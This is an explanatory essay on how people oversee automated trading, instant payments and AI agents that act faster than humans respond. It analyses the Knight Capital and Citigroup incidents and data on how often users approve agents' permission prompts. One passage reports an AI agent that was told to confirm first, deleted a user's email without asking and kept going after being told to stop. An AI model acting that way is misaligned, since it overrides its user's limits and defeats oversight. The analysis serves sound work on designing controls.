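# Overseeing automated trading, payments and AI agents that act faster than people can respond

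## How trades, payments and AI agents' actions take effect

Automated trading systems, instant payment systems and AI agents can all complete an action before anyone notices that it is wrong. An automated trading system buys and sells shares, bonds or currencies, often many times a second, according to rules its owners set in advance. An instant payment system moves money between bank accounts within seconds, at any hour. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions itself. Each action it takes through other software, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment, is called a tool call.

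People are still responsible for what these systems do, and ordinary supervision assumes that they have time to step in. How much time they have depends on the steps between an action's decision and its effect, and on the step at which the action becomes final. A payment or trade is final once the party that made it can no longer cancel it.

### One order, one transfer, one tool call

To place an order for 500 shares, a trading firm's software reads the latest prices and sets a price and quantity. This takes microseconds (millionths of a second) in software built for speed and milliseconds in slower programs. The firm's automatic checks on the order add little time. Firms that compete on speed keep their computers in the same building as the exchange's, so their orders arrive almost at once, whereas an order from another city may take several milliseconds. The exchange's matching engine,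 the program that pairs buyers with sellers, then looks for a seller at that price, usually in well under a millisecond.

If the engine finds a seller, the trade is done and the firm cannot cancel it. Otherwise the order waits, and the firm can still cancel it as long as the cancellation reaches the engine before a seller's order does. Shares and money change hands one business day later in the United States and two in Britain, but the buyer has no right to withdraw in the meantime. Even fast automated trades took several seconds to execute around 2000, but by 2010 they took milliseconds or less.

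The payer's part of an instant bank transfer takes the longest. Typing in the recipient and the amount takes perhaps half a minute, and the bank may need another second or two to compare the recipient's name with the name on the account. Once the payer confirms, the bank checks the balance, scores the payment for signs of fraud and sends a message to the recipient's bank, which accepts or rejects the payment. In the euro area, the law requires the money to reach the recipient within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. Payments through Britain's Faster Payments system also usually arrive within seconds, but they can take up to two hours.

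European and British law generally bars the payer from revoking such an order once the payer's bank has received it. The payer is therefore committed on tapping the confirm button, before any money has moved. Older systems gave payers more time to correct mistakes. A salary payment through Bacs, the British batch system, takes three working days, and an employer who spots a mistake early can often recall it.

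To make a tool call, the language model inside an AI agent writes out the action it has chosen, such as a command to delete a folder or a request to pay an invoice. This takes a few seconds, or longer if the model reasons at length first. Ordinary software around the model then reads the text and carries out the action. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) come from a group of industry and academic experts that the Bank convenes with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They define the harness as the software layer that manages the model's execution and its interaction with other systems, and the execution boundary as the controls that separate the model's probabilistic reasoning from the deterministic actions that follow.

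A firm that wants to check an AI agent's action before it takes effect has to do so after the model writes the call requesting it and before software executes that call. An automatic check takes milliseconds. The action itself may take anything from milliseconds to minutes. The result then goes back to the model, which writes its next call.

How easily a tool call can be reversed depends on what it does. A user can delete a draft email but cannot unsend a sent one. A call that places a stock order or makes an instant transfer becomes final when the order or transfer does. The several seconds the model spent composing the call do not make it any easier to reverse afterwards.

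### In the loop and on the loop

When a human is in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it, so slow human responses delay every action, good or bad. When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Actions then go ahead without delay, but a slow response increases exposure, which is the amount that a firm or customer can lose or wrongly commit before somebody stops the fault.

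Human response time, the measure that matters for supervision, runs from the start of a fault until a person has noticed it, understood it, decided what to do and stopped it. Someone waiting for a light to flash can press a button in about a quarter of a second, but that figure has little to do with supervision.

Whether people notice an error depends on whether anything alerts them to it. An alarm on a trading desk may sound within a second of a strange order, while a mistaken payment can go unseen until a customer reads a bank statement. Even slow errors can be hard to notice. Members of the Bank of England's consortium described correlated AI errors that spread gradually across firms and may become apparent only when someone compares firms. Staff at any single firm could miss them even while monitoring carefully.

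Understanding what is happening often takes the longest. A screen full of unexpected orders might mean broken software, bad price data or a correct strategy on an unusual day, and the right response differs in each case. The decision to act then depends on what harm it would do and who has the authority to make it. Halting a payment system, for example, also stops people's wages, and a junior employee may hesitate to do it. Acting takes a moment if the firm has a kill switch, a control that immediately stops one firm's or one system's activity and cancels anything pending. Without one, somebody has to find the right machine. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital flooded the market with unintended orders. The firm needed about 45 minutes to stop it, and faster physical reactions would have made almost no difference.

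### Three ways in which people fall behind

Automated trading programs send orders too fast for a person to review each one. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second and an excellent supervisor stops it in one minute, it has already sent 60,000 orders, and any that were matched with a counterparty are final. Requiring a person to approve every order would make this kind of trading impossible, since even at two seconds per order, approving one second's orders would take more than half an hour. People can still approve the overall strategy, or a large order before software splits it into small ones.

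Even a single instant payment can escape supervision. An ordinary transfer already has a human in the loop, because the payer checks the amount and confirms it. But if a fraudster has persuaded the payer to send the money, the approval is real and the payment is still wrong. Even if the payer realises this only a minute later, the money is already in the other account, and the bank's staff have had no chance to intervene. Any protection must work before the payer confirms or within the few seconds afterwards, when only software can act quickly enough.

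An AI agent's individual steps are slow enough for a person to follow, but there are many of them and each is hard to judge. An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds for eight hours makes 2,880 calls. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each needs 24 hours of uninterrupted reading, and if the agent waits for every approval, the eight-hour job takes 32. Thirty seconds is also optimistic, because whether a command to overwrite a file is sensible may depend on something the agent read two hours earlier, which the reviewer would have to find. A sequence of calls can also do damage even when each call looks harmless. For example, an agent might read an email, copy the account number in it, use that number to update a supplier's details, and then pay the supplier's next invoice.

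This workload is growing. In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, noted that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months in 2019 and every four months by 2024 (Breeden, 2026). Task length here is the time a skilled person would need, so it doesn't convert directly into hours of agent activity, but longer tasks do mean longer runs for somebody to check.

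The three problems can also occur together. An AI agent with access to a brokerage account takes a long, hard-to-follow series of steps, and any order it places becomes final in milliseconds. People can also respond too late to a problem that spans a whole market. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. If many agents move deposits and investments in response to similar information, banks and regulators may have less time to respond to a shortage of cash. This could happen even when each agent is doing what its owner intended, so there would be no faulty program to find and switch off.

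### How far AI agents already trade and pay

Trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, Breeden said in June 2026, but added that this could change quickly. In shopping, agents mostly recommended products and people then paid. Technology companies, payment system operators and merchants were working to automate payment too, so that a customer could tell an agent to book a holiday or refill the fridge and leave it to make the purchase.

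Headline adoption figures make agents look much more established than that. Seers's Reuters report on the speech, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI. "Using" may include experimenting. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of what is probably the same survey, describes over half of firms as experimenting with agents and around 21% as past the pilot stage. Most of that 21% are probably young financial technology companies.

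Better evidence arrived in October. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey of its kind that the Bank has run with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents. The breakdown by autonomy matters more for supervision, and a firm could report several levels at once:

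| What the firm's agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. No more than 9% expected to use agents within the coming year for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Productivity and coding agents were the most common kinds. The firms chose to answer, and a small insurer may count as much as a large bank, so these percentages are weak evidence of what share of the country's money agents handle. They are consistent, however, with what Breeden described in June and with the Financial Policy Committee's view in November, as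 reported by Business Quarter, that the use of agents in systemically important functions remained limited.

DIGIT also found that only around half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring, although 94% had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards. This deserves more attention than the 2%, because a human on the loop has to monitor the agents to oversee them. For the 46% of firms whose agents already act within predefined rules, those rules may in practice be most of the supervision.

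The survey counts agents that firms deploy. It would not capture agents that customers bring with them, where change was faster in 2026. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026), written in August, dates the first connections between brokers' platforms and AI agents to about six months earlier. In June, the broker ThinkMarkets released a plug-in that lets general-purpose models such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT operate a customer's trading account. Robinhood, IG Group and eToro also offer connections, as do MetaQuotes and Spotware, which supply trading software to much of the industry. Of ten major brokers and platforms with such connections, nine allow Claude, which gives some support to the worry that many agents could react alike.

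Robinhood opened its agent accounts in July, and within a month at least 50,000 of its roughly 14 million active users, or about one in 280, had shown interest. It is unclear how many of them let an agent trade, or with how much money. At ThinkMarkets, most customers used the plug-in for analysis and research, though the company's chief executive told Adoni that trading volume from the plug-in had begun to rise. In recent public contests in which leading models traded with real money, most lost money and traded too often, and the models made very different decisions when given the same instructions.

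These accounts mix the two kinds of oversight. Robinhood's customers can cap the money and assets that an agent can reach, watch what it does and disconnect it, which puts them on the loop. They can also opt in to approving every credit card purchase by hand, which puts them in the loop. For trades, Robinhood told Adoni that agents will show customers a preview of the order "when appropriate". Customers who switch on an agent to avoid watching charts will presumably not watch the agent constantly either.

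### The Bank of England's judgement on the human in the loop

Breeden said in a June speech that existing frameworks were not built with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". Regulators had mostly avoided saying this until then. Breeden added that more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability might be necessary, and raised the possibility of a way to halt trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

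The Bank had sounded more comfortable three months earlier. In a letter of 1 April to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden defended rules that apply equally to all technologies, and described work to keep existing regulation "flexible, outcomes-focussed and effective". The FCA had taken a similar line in December 2025. According to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said that agents bring new risks mainly because of the speed at which they act. She said the regulator would apply its existing rules, which hold senior managers personally accountable for failures and require firms to put customers' interests first.

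Seers read the speech as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were enough. That seems right, but the shift is only potential. Breeden announced no rule, and according to the April letter, the Bank was already keeping under review whether it needed further guardrails. The speech was new in that a senior official said that having a human in the loop, the safeguard firms turn to first, would not cover everything. Members of the Bank of England's consortium had made a similar but milder point that month, noting that firms rely widely on a human in the loop and that this may not be practical in all contexts.

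The speech offered no figures to support the judgement. In the question session afterwards, by Adoni's account, Breeden tied it to the speed of agentic trading, where it is plainly correct and has been true of automated trading for years. It also seems to hold for long runs of tool calls, because a person would have to read thousands of steps. It is weakest for a household's agent that buys something twice a week, because a person can easily approve two purchases, and Robinhood already sells a product with that option. The judgement is only about people approving all agent actions. Nothing in the speech implies that they should approve none, and Breeden did not say which ones they should still approve.

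British authorities have since moved towards controls that don't depend on a person approving each step. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported in September that the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted an AI kill switch before new rules arrive. The FCA plans a framework for "agentic finance" that will cover an agent's identity, the authority its user has delegated to it, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November draws on recent incidents in which agents acted against their users' or developers' intentions. It calls for robust access controls and monitoring, to make unintended actions rarer and limit the damage they do, and for rigorous testing of both models and controls.

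## Measuring how far a fault runs before a person can stop it

A rough estimate of exposure needs the rate at which the faulty system commits money or makes changes, the time a person takes to respond, and the amount of activity still in progress when the stop takes effect.

exposure ≈ rate × human response time + amount still in progress

If a system wrongly commits $1,000 a second and somebody stops it after five minutes, it has committed $300,000. If another $20,000 of its orders are waiting at an exchange and the stop doesn't cancel them, the exposure is $320,000. The damage is also limited, because a faulty system can't spend more than the account holds or delete more files than exist.

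Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, makes much the same estimate for weapons. Scharre defines "damage potential" as the harm an autonomous system could do before a person corrects it. It depends on how hazardous the task is, how fast the system works, how long correction takes, how far the weapon can reach and how much ammunition it carries, which again sets a ceiling. Identical systems tend to share software flaws, so Scharre would add up the damage potential of every copy in use.

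Having a person on the loop lowers exposure only if that person can respond before most of the damage is done. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed, where a passenger who can grab the wheel but isn't paying attention has only "the illusion of control". As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people might be too slow to control their machines effectively, even machines no cleverer than themselves.

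The estimate gives the amount wrongly committed, which is usually more than the amount eventually lost. For example, a firm can sell shares it bought by mistake, though often for less than it paid.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against the firm. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US securities markets.)

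Knight used a program called SMARS to split a customer's order, the "parent", into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg could not detect when a parent order was filled, so it would keep sending child orders if anything switched it on.

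In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its new code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once activated it. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked. When the programme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth.

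Only 212 parent orders reached the defective code. In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of child orders for them, which led to over 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

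Together the positions came to $6.65 billion. Over the 2,700 seconds, Knight averaged about 1,480 executions and $2.5 million of new positions per second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up. At the average rate, the account would have passed that limit in about 0.8 seconds. Knight had not linked the limit to any automatic control, so the orders kept going out.

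These are averages, and the SEC's order has no minute-by-minute figures. The rate may well have been lower at first, when only one server was faulty, but even at a tenth of the average the account would have passed its limit in about eight seconds. The dollar rate could also be too low, because purchases and sales of the same stock cancel out in a net position.

The table shows what an earlier stop might have saved, assuming the average rate throughout and a loss of about 7% of the position, as in the actual event.

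| Time until the fault stops | Unwanted position | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The estimated losses for the earlier stops are probably too high. Knight traded so heavily that it moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, it made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Smaller positions would probably have cost proportionally less to close.

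The amount still in progress at the end is unknown. Knight's position limits did not count orders it had sent that were not yet filled, so its staff might have struggled to work out this amount at the time.

### Where the 45 minutes went

Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the account. They were using a monitoring tool called PMON, which raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them by heart. PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy and then gave inaccurate figures.

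Working out what was wrong took much longer. The account held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The best clue was a set of 97 emails that an internal system had sent to a group of Knight staff from 8:01 that morning, naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened. The first arrived 89 minutes before the open, so Knight had about twice as long to prevent the fault as it later took to stop it.

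Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Its technology team tried to find and repair the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, since undoing the latest change is a sensible thing to try when software breaks. This made the problem worse because it left the old Power Peg code on all eight servers while orders were still arriving with the flag that started it.

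So people took very little of the 45 minutes to notice the fault, and seem to have spent most of it understanding the fault and deciding what to do. If somebody had had clear instructions to disconnect SMARS whenever an unexplained position appeared, they could probably have stopped it within five minutes. On the table's assumptions, that would have avoided roughly $400 million of the loss without anyone reacting faster or knowing what Power Peg was.

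### Speed or poor design

Speed explains the size of the loss. A clerk with the same misunderstanding who placed one unwanted order every ten seconds would make 270 trades in 45 minutes. Knight's average execution added about $1,660 to its position, so at that size the clerk would end up with roughly $450,000 of unwanted shares, well within the account's limit.

But Knight could have avoided nearly all of it without trading more slowly. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the missed server and averted the event. A control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have easily detected the fault, since millions went out for the 212 that came in. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group if their losses passed a limit. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading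 desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't examine more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders.

In the SEC's view, speed without appropriate controls "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). A regulator enforcing a rule about controls will tend to find that controls were the problem. Even so, the missed server, the unread emails and the unconnected limit don't depend on how one interprets the rule.

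Faulty algorithms were common at the time but seldom caused a loss like Knight's. Researchers interviewed more than 30 people and firms across the industry for the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012). Two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money, two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange interviewed had had at least one algorithm run out of control. The sample is biased because it includes only firms that survived to be interviewed, but it suggests that a fault in a fast system usually doesn't ruin the firm.

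The same interviews show that speed was one reason the designs were poor, which makes it harder to blame design alone. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time. A few changed old code and had it trading within minutes. At one firm, the fix for a runaway algorithm introduced the bug that caused another. Competition to be fast therefore both sped up trading and weakened the controls on it.

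Poor design still explains what happened at Knight better than speed does. Several inexpensive measures would have prevented or contained the fault even at full trading speed, whereas if SMARS had run a hundred times slower, Knight would still have built up unwanted positions at $25,000 a second until somebody understood the problem. Speed removed the margin for poor design, while a slow system with an unread alarm and no shutdown procedure may run for years without serious trouble.

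### Price moves that end before anyone can react

Knight's staff had time to intervene, but some price moves are over before a person could do anything. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves in which a price changed in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or roughly 15 every trading day. They published the research in 2013 under the better-known title "Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time".

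Johnson and colleagues then asked whether the shortest events differed in kind from longer ones. Among events lasting over a second, sizes followed a power law, a pattern common in financial markets in which larger moves become rarer at a regular rate. The pattern broke down when they included events shorter than about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities a person needs about a second to notice something and react. They concluded that below these times the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which algorithms alone set prices.

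Their explanation is that simple, fast algorithms crowd into the same strategies. In their model, N traders each choose between strategies based on the last *m* price moves, and there are 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. Slower traders can use a longer history, so *m* is large and few of them share a strategy. Their orders mostly cancel out, and price swings grow only with the square root of N. Very fast algorithms have to be simple, so *m* is small, many traders buy or sell together, and price swings grow in proportion to N.

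For example, 1,000 traders using the last ten moves have 2,048 strategies among them, and the model's formula gives a typical price swing of about 23 units. If they use only the last three moves, they have 16 strategies, and the typical swing is between 144 and 204 units. The model thus produces sudden large moves without outside news or a malfunction in any individual program.

It is unclear whether this happens in real markets. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that other explanations were possible and that telling them apart might require data on who made each trade. The match with chess players' reactions is suggestive at best, because many things about a market could change between half a second and a second.

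Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed market rules instead. They examined 5,140 mini flash crashes from four turbulent months and traced 67.85% to intermarket sweep orders. Such an order trades immediately at one exchange, without being rerouted to better prices elsewhere. The trader has to send matching orders to other exchanges that show the best price, but US rules protected only that price, not the offers just behind it. A large sweep order could therefore use up one exchange's offers and push the price a long way while other exchanges still had plenty of shares at better prices. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, 57 of them from sweep orders.

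Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because rises and falls were about equally common, which a rule aimed at falling prices could not explain. That argument doesn't apply to Golub and colleagues' explanation, since sweep orders can push prices in either direction.

In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) questioned whether mini flash crashes needed fast algorithms. They found 5,529 of these crashes in large US stocks in 2007 and 2008. In close to 60% of them, a single order had moved the best available price by at least half a per cent. A person can send one large order, but only software can send a burst of small ones within milliseconds. People could therefore have caused many of the crashes, but the finding doesn't show that they did, because software sends large orders too. The data recorded times only to the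 nearest second, which is a serious limitation for studying events this short.

The same group later used much more precise data on 100 heavily traded stocks in each year and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025, *Ultrafast Extreme Events*). The increase is weak evidence of a trend, because 444 of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, during that January's frenzy of trading by small investors. More usefully, the group found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events. The largest jumps also tended to follow relatively little trading. Both findings suggest a temporary shortage of waiting orders, in which almost anyone's trade can move the price sharply. Henrichs and colleagues argue that it then makes no difference whether the trader is a person or a machine, though they had no data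 on who was trading.

Studies that separated types of trader give a more mixed picture. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders set off extreme price shocks, but found that they made them worse. They also warned that results depend heavily on how researchers identify a shock. FCA researchers found that the firms driving such moves in British shares were mainly brokers trading for clients. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* found that fast traders used up other people's waiting orders when they were most needed, even when the exchange was rewarding the fast traders for supplying such orders. Slower traders supplied orders instead and bought at the reduced price.

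There is good evidence that these events happen, but not that machines reacting to one another cause most of them. Thin markets and large orders probably start many of them, and fast traders can add to them.

For someone supervising a trading system, an event's duration matters more than its cause. A person who needs ten seconds to respond to a half-second event can't affect the exposure, and cutting the response time to five seconds doesn't change that. Firms also can't count on prices recovering. In Braun and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the events had almost fully reversed after one trade, but about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the move after 100 trades.

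### A payment fraud and an agent deleting files

The estimate also works for payments and AI agents, although different parts of it matter most. The figures in both examples below are hypothetical.

A fraudster gets into a company's online bank account, which holds £300,000, and sends £5,000 every 20 seconds, or £15,000 a minute. The finance manager sees a text alert after six minutes, spends five minutes getting through to the bank, and waits another four while the bank freezes the account. By then £225,000 has gone and one more £5,000 payment is on its way, for a total exposure of £230,000. If the company and the bank had taken ten minutes instead of fifteen, they would have saved £75,000. But a faster response helps only if it comes before the account is empty, which takes 20 minutes. If the manager normally looks at the account once a day, checking every hour instead would probably save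 nothing.

If a fraudster talks a customer into a single instant transfer, the whole payment is exposed, however soon the customer notices the fraud. A quick response can only improve the chance of getting the money back.

With an AI agent, the difficulty is choosing what to count, because the number of tool calls can badly understate the damage. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to clear old material from a shared drive, and the agent misreads which projects have finished. It makes only one tool call every ten seconds, but each call deletes a folder of about 200 files. If the manager comes back from lunch after 30 minutes and stops the agent immediately, it will already have made 180 calls and deleted about 36,000 files.

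Now suppose the agent's last call, made just before the manager returned, told the storage system to delete an archive of 50,000 files. The manager closes the agent, but the storage system keeps running the command it has already received. The final exposure is 86,000 files, more than half of them from the command still in progress when the manager pressed stop. Anyone estimating exposure for a real agent needs to know the most a single call can do, and whether stopping the agent also stops a command already running.

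## Choosing which actions wait for a person's approval

If the agent in the last example had needed permission to delete the archive, the 50,000 files would still have been there when the manager returned from lunch. But approval works only if the person refuses bad actions, and people who get many requests tend to approve nearly all of them.

### When it is worth asking

Asking a person makes sense when the expected saving is larger than the cost:

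chance the action is wrong × chance the reviewer catches it × loss if it goes ahead > cost of asking

The cost of a review includes the reviewer's time, the delay, and any good actions the reviewer refuses by mistake. Suppose an agent makes payments of $10,000, one in 1,000 goes to the wrong account, and nobody can get the money back. A reviewer who catches half the errors saves an average of $5 per payment. If each review takes two minutes and the reviewer earns $60 an hour, the time costs $2, so the review is worth doing. If the reviewer catches only 14% of the errors, the review saves $1.40 and isn't worth doing.

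Large or irreversible actions should wait for a person's approval because the possible loss is high. Unfamiliar actions, such as a first payment to a new supplier or a command the agent has never run, should also wait because they are more likely to be wrong. The reviewer needs evidence that would reveal a mistake, time to read it, and enough authority to say no without getting into trouble for the delay. Without these, the reviewer catches almost no mistakes and the approval only delays the action.

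Relatively few actions may need this treatment. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined nearly a million tool calls by the company's customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the eight-hour run of 2,880 calls described earlier would contain about 23 irreversible ones. A reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each would need about 12 minutes, instead of the 24 hours needed to review every call. The share could be quite different for any given agent. Nearly half the calls in the study came from software engineering, where it is often easy to restore an earlier version, and an agent that pays invoices would have a much higher share of irreversible calls. Claude also classified the calls one at a time, so it could not spot harm that builds up over several calls.

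Software outside the model has to enforce the wait for approval, because a model may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking her, and continued after she told it to stop.

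### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives an almost minute-by-minute account. A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader was selling a basket of the index's European shares to offset part of the bank's resulting risk.

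The tool traders could use to build such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly. The order system accepted either the basket's value or a number of index units. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each worth about $7,700, which created orders in 349 stocks across 13 countries. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the total value. Its price feed was down, so the system used a default price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

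At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, also investigated. According to its *Final Notice* (2024), the trader could not override the 65 warnings from hard limits but could override the rest, which came from soft limits. One soft limit applied to the basket's total value, or "wave notional", but instead of giving the total, the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down.

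The hard limits cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader then got a second pop-up for final confirmation of the rest. Unlike the first, it showed the total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

The orders went to Citigroup's trading algorithms, which rejected seven of them, worth $7 billion, because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday. The algorithms began selling the remaining $189 billion in small slices, a process meant to last all day. During the selling, automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion.

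The staff responsible for monitoring did not step in. Within six seconds, 284 alerts had reached a monitoring screen, each for an order above $25 million. The team that normally watched this screen was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually looked after clients' orders. As share prices fell, that desk phoned around the bank and read newswires to find out why, but did not escalate the alerts. Another team's monitoring system had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the selling had stopped, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

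The trader found the mistake after a risk screen at 09:07 showed a position of minus $800 million, and growing quickly, instead of plus $1.075 billion. The trader went back to the order system and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. A broad European share index had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators later fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

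Knight Capital's staff saw the problem almost immediately but struggled to understand it. The Citigroup trader took more than ten of the 14 minutes to notice a problem, but only three and a half more to find the error and stop it.

### What software stopped and what people stopped

| Control | Who or what acted | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits when the trader entered the order | Software | $248 billion |
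| Pop-up with 711 warnings | Trader | None |
| Final confirmation showing $196 billion | Trader | None |
| Rejections for missing data and closed markets | Software | $7 billion |
| Suspensions during the selling | Software | $163 billion |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | Two monitoring teams | None |
| Cancellation after a look at the risk screen | Trader | About $23 billion |

Software stopped about 94% of the mistaken value, but the basket was so oversized, at more than 7,000 times the intended sale, that $24.6 billion could still trade when the trader cancelled, over 400 times the intended amount. The $7 billion of rejections were unrelated to the order's size and depended partly on the date. None of the automatic controls that worked checked the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on a basket's total value since 2013, and the FCA found that the same limit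 in London would have prevented the incident.

The trader recognised the mistake only at the fourth chance, after missing it in the value field and two pop-ups. The PRA noted that traders could easily "click through" the 711 warnings, and the FCA criticised Citigroup for not making them scroll down. That would have meant 40 screenfuls, and I expect most people would learn to scroll past them quickly.

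The second pop-up's failure is harder to explain, because it showed one correct figure to someone with the time and authority to cancel. When it appeared, the trader was trying to send an order, whereas at 09:07 the trader was checking a result against an expected number. People may pay more attention to a figure they have looked for than to one they must get past to finish a task.

### How often people refuse an AI agent

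Approval prompts for AI agents have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

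Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused six that the check had missed, so adding a human reviewer after the check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

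Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and someone protecting a company's live database would probably be more careful. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss because every tester worked in the same artificial setting.

Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February data, new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, which is plausible. But interrupting works only for actions that are slow or reversible, and many interruptions had little to do with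 safety, since users often stepped in to supply missing information or because the agent was slow.

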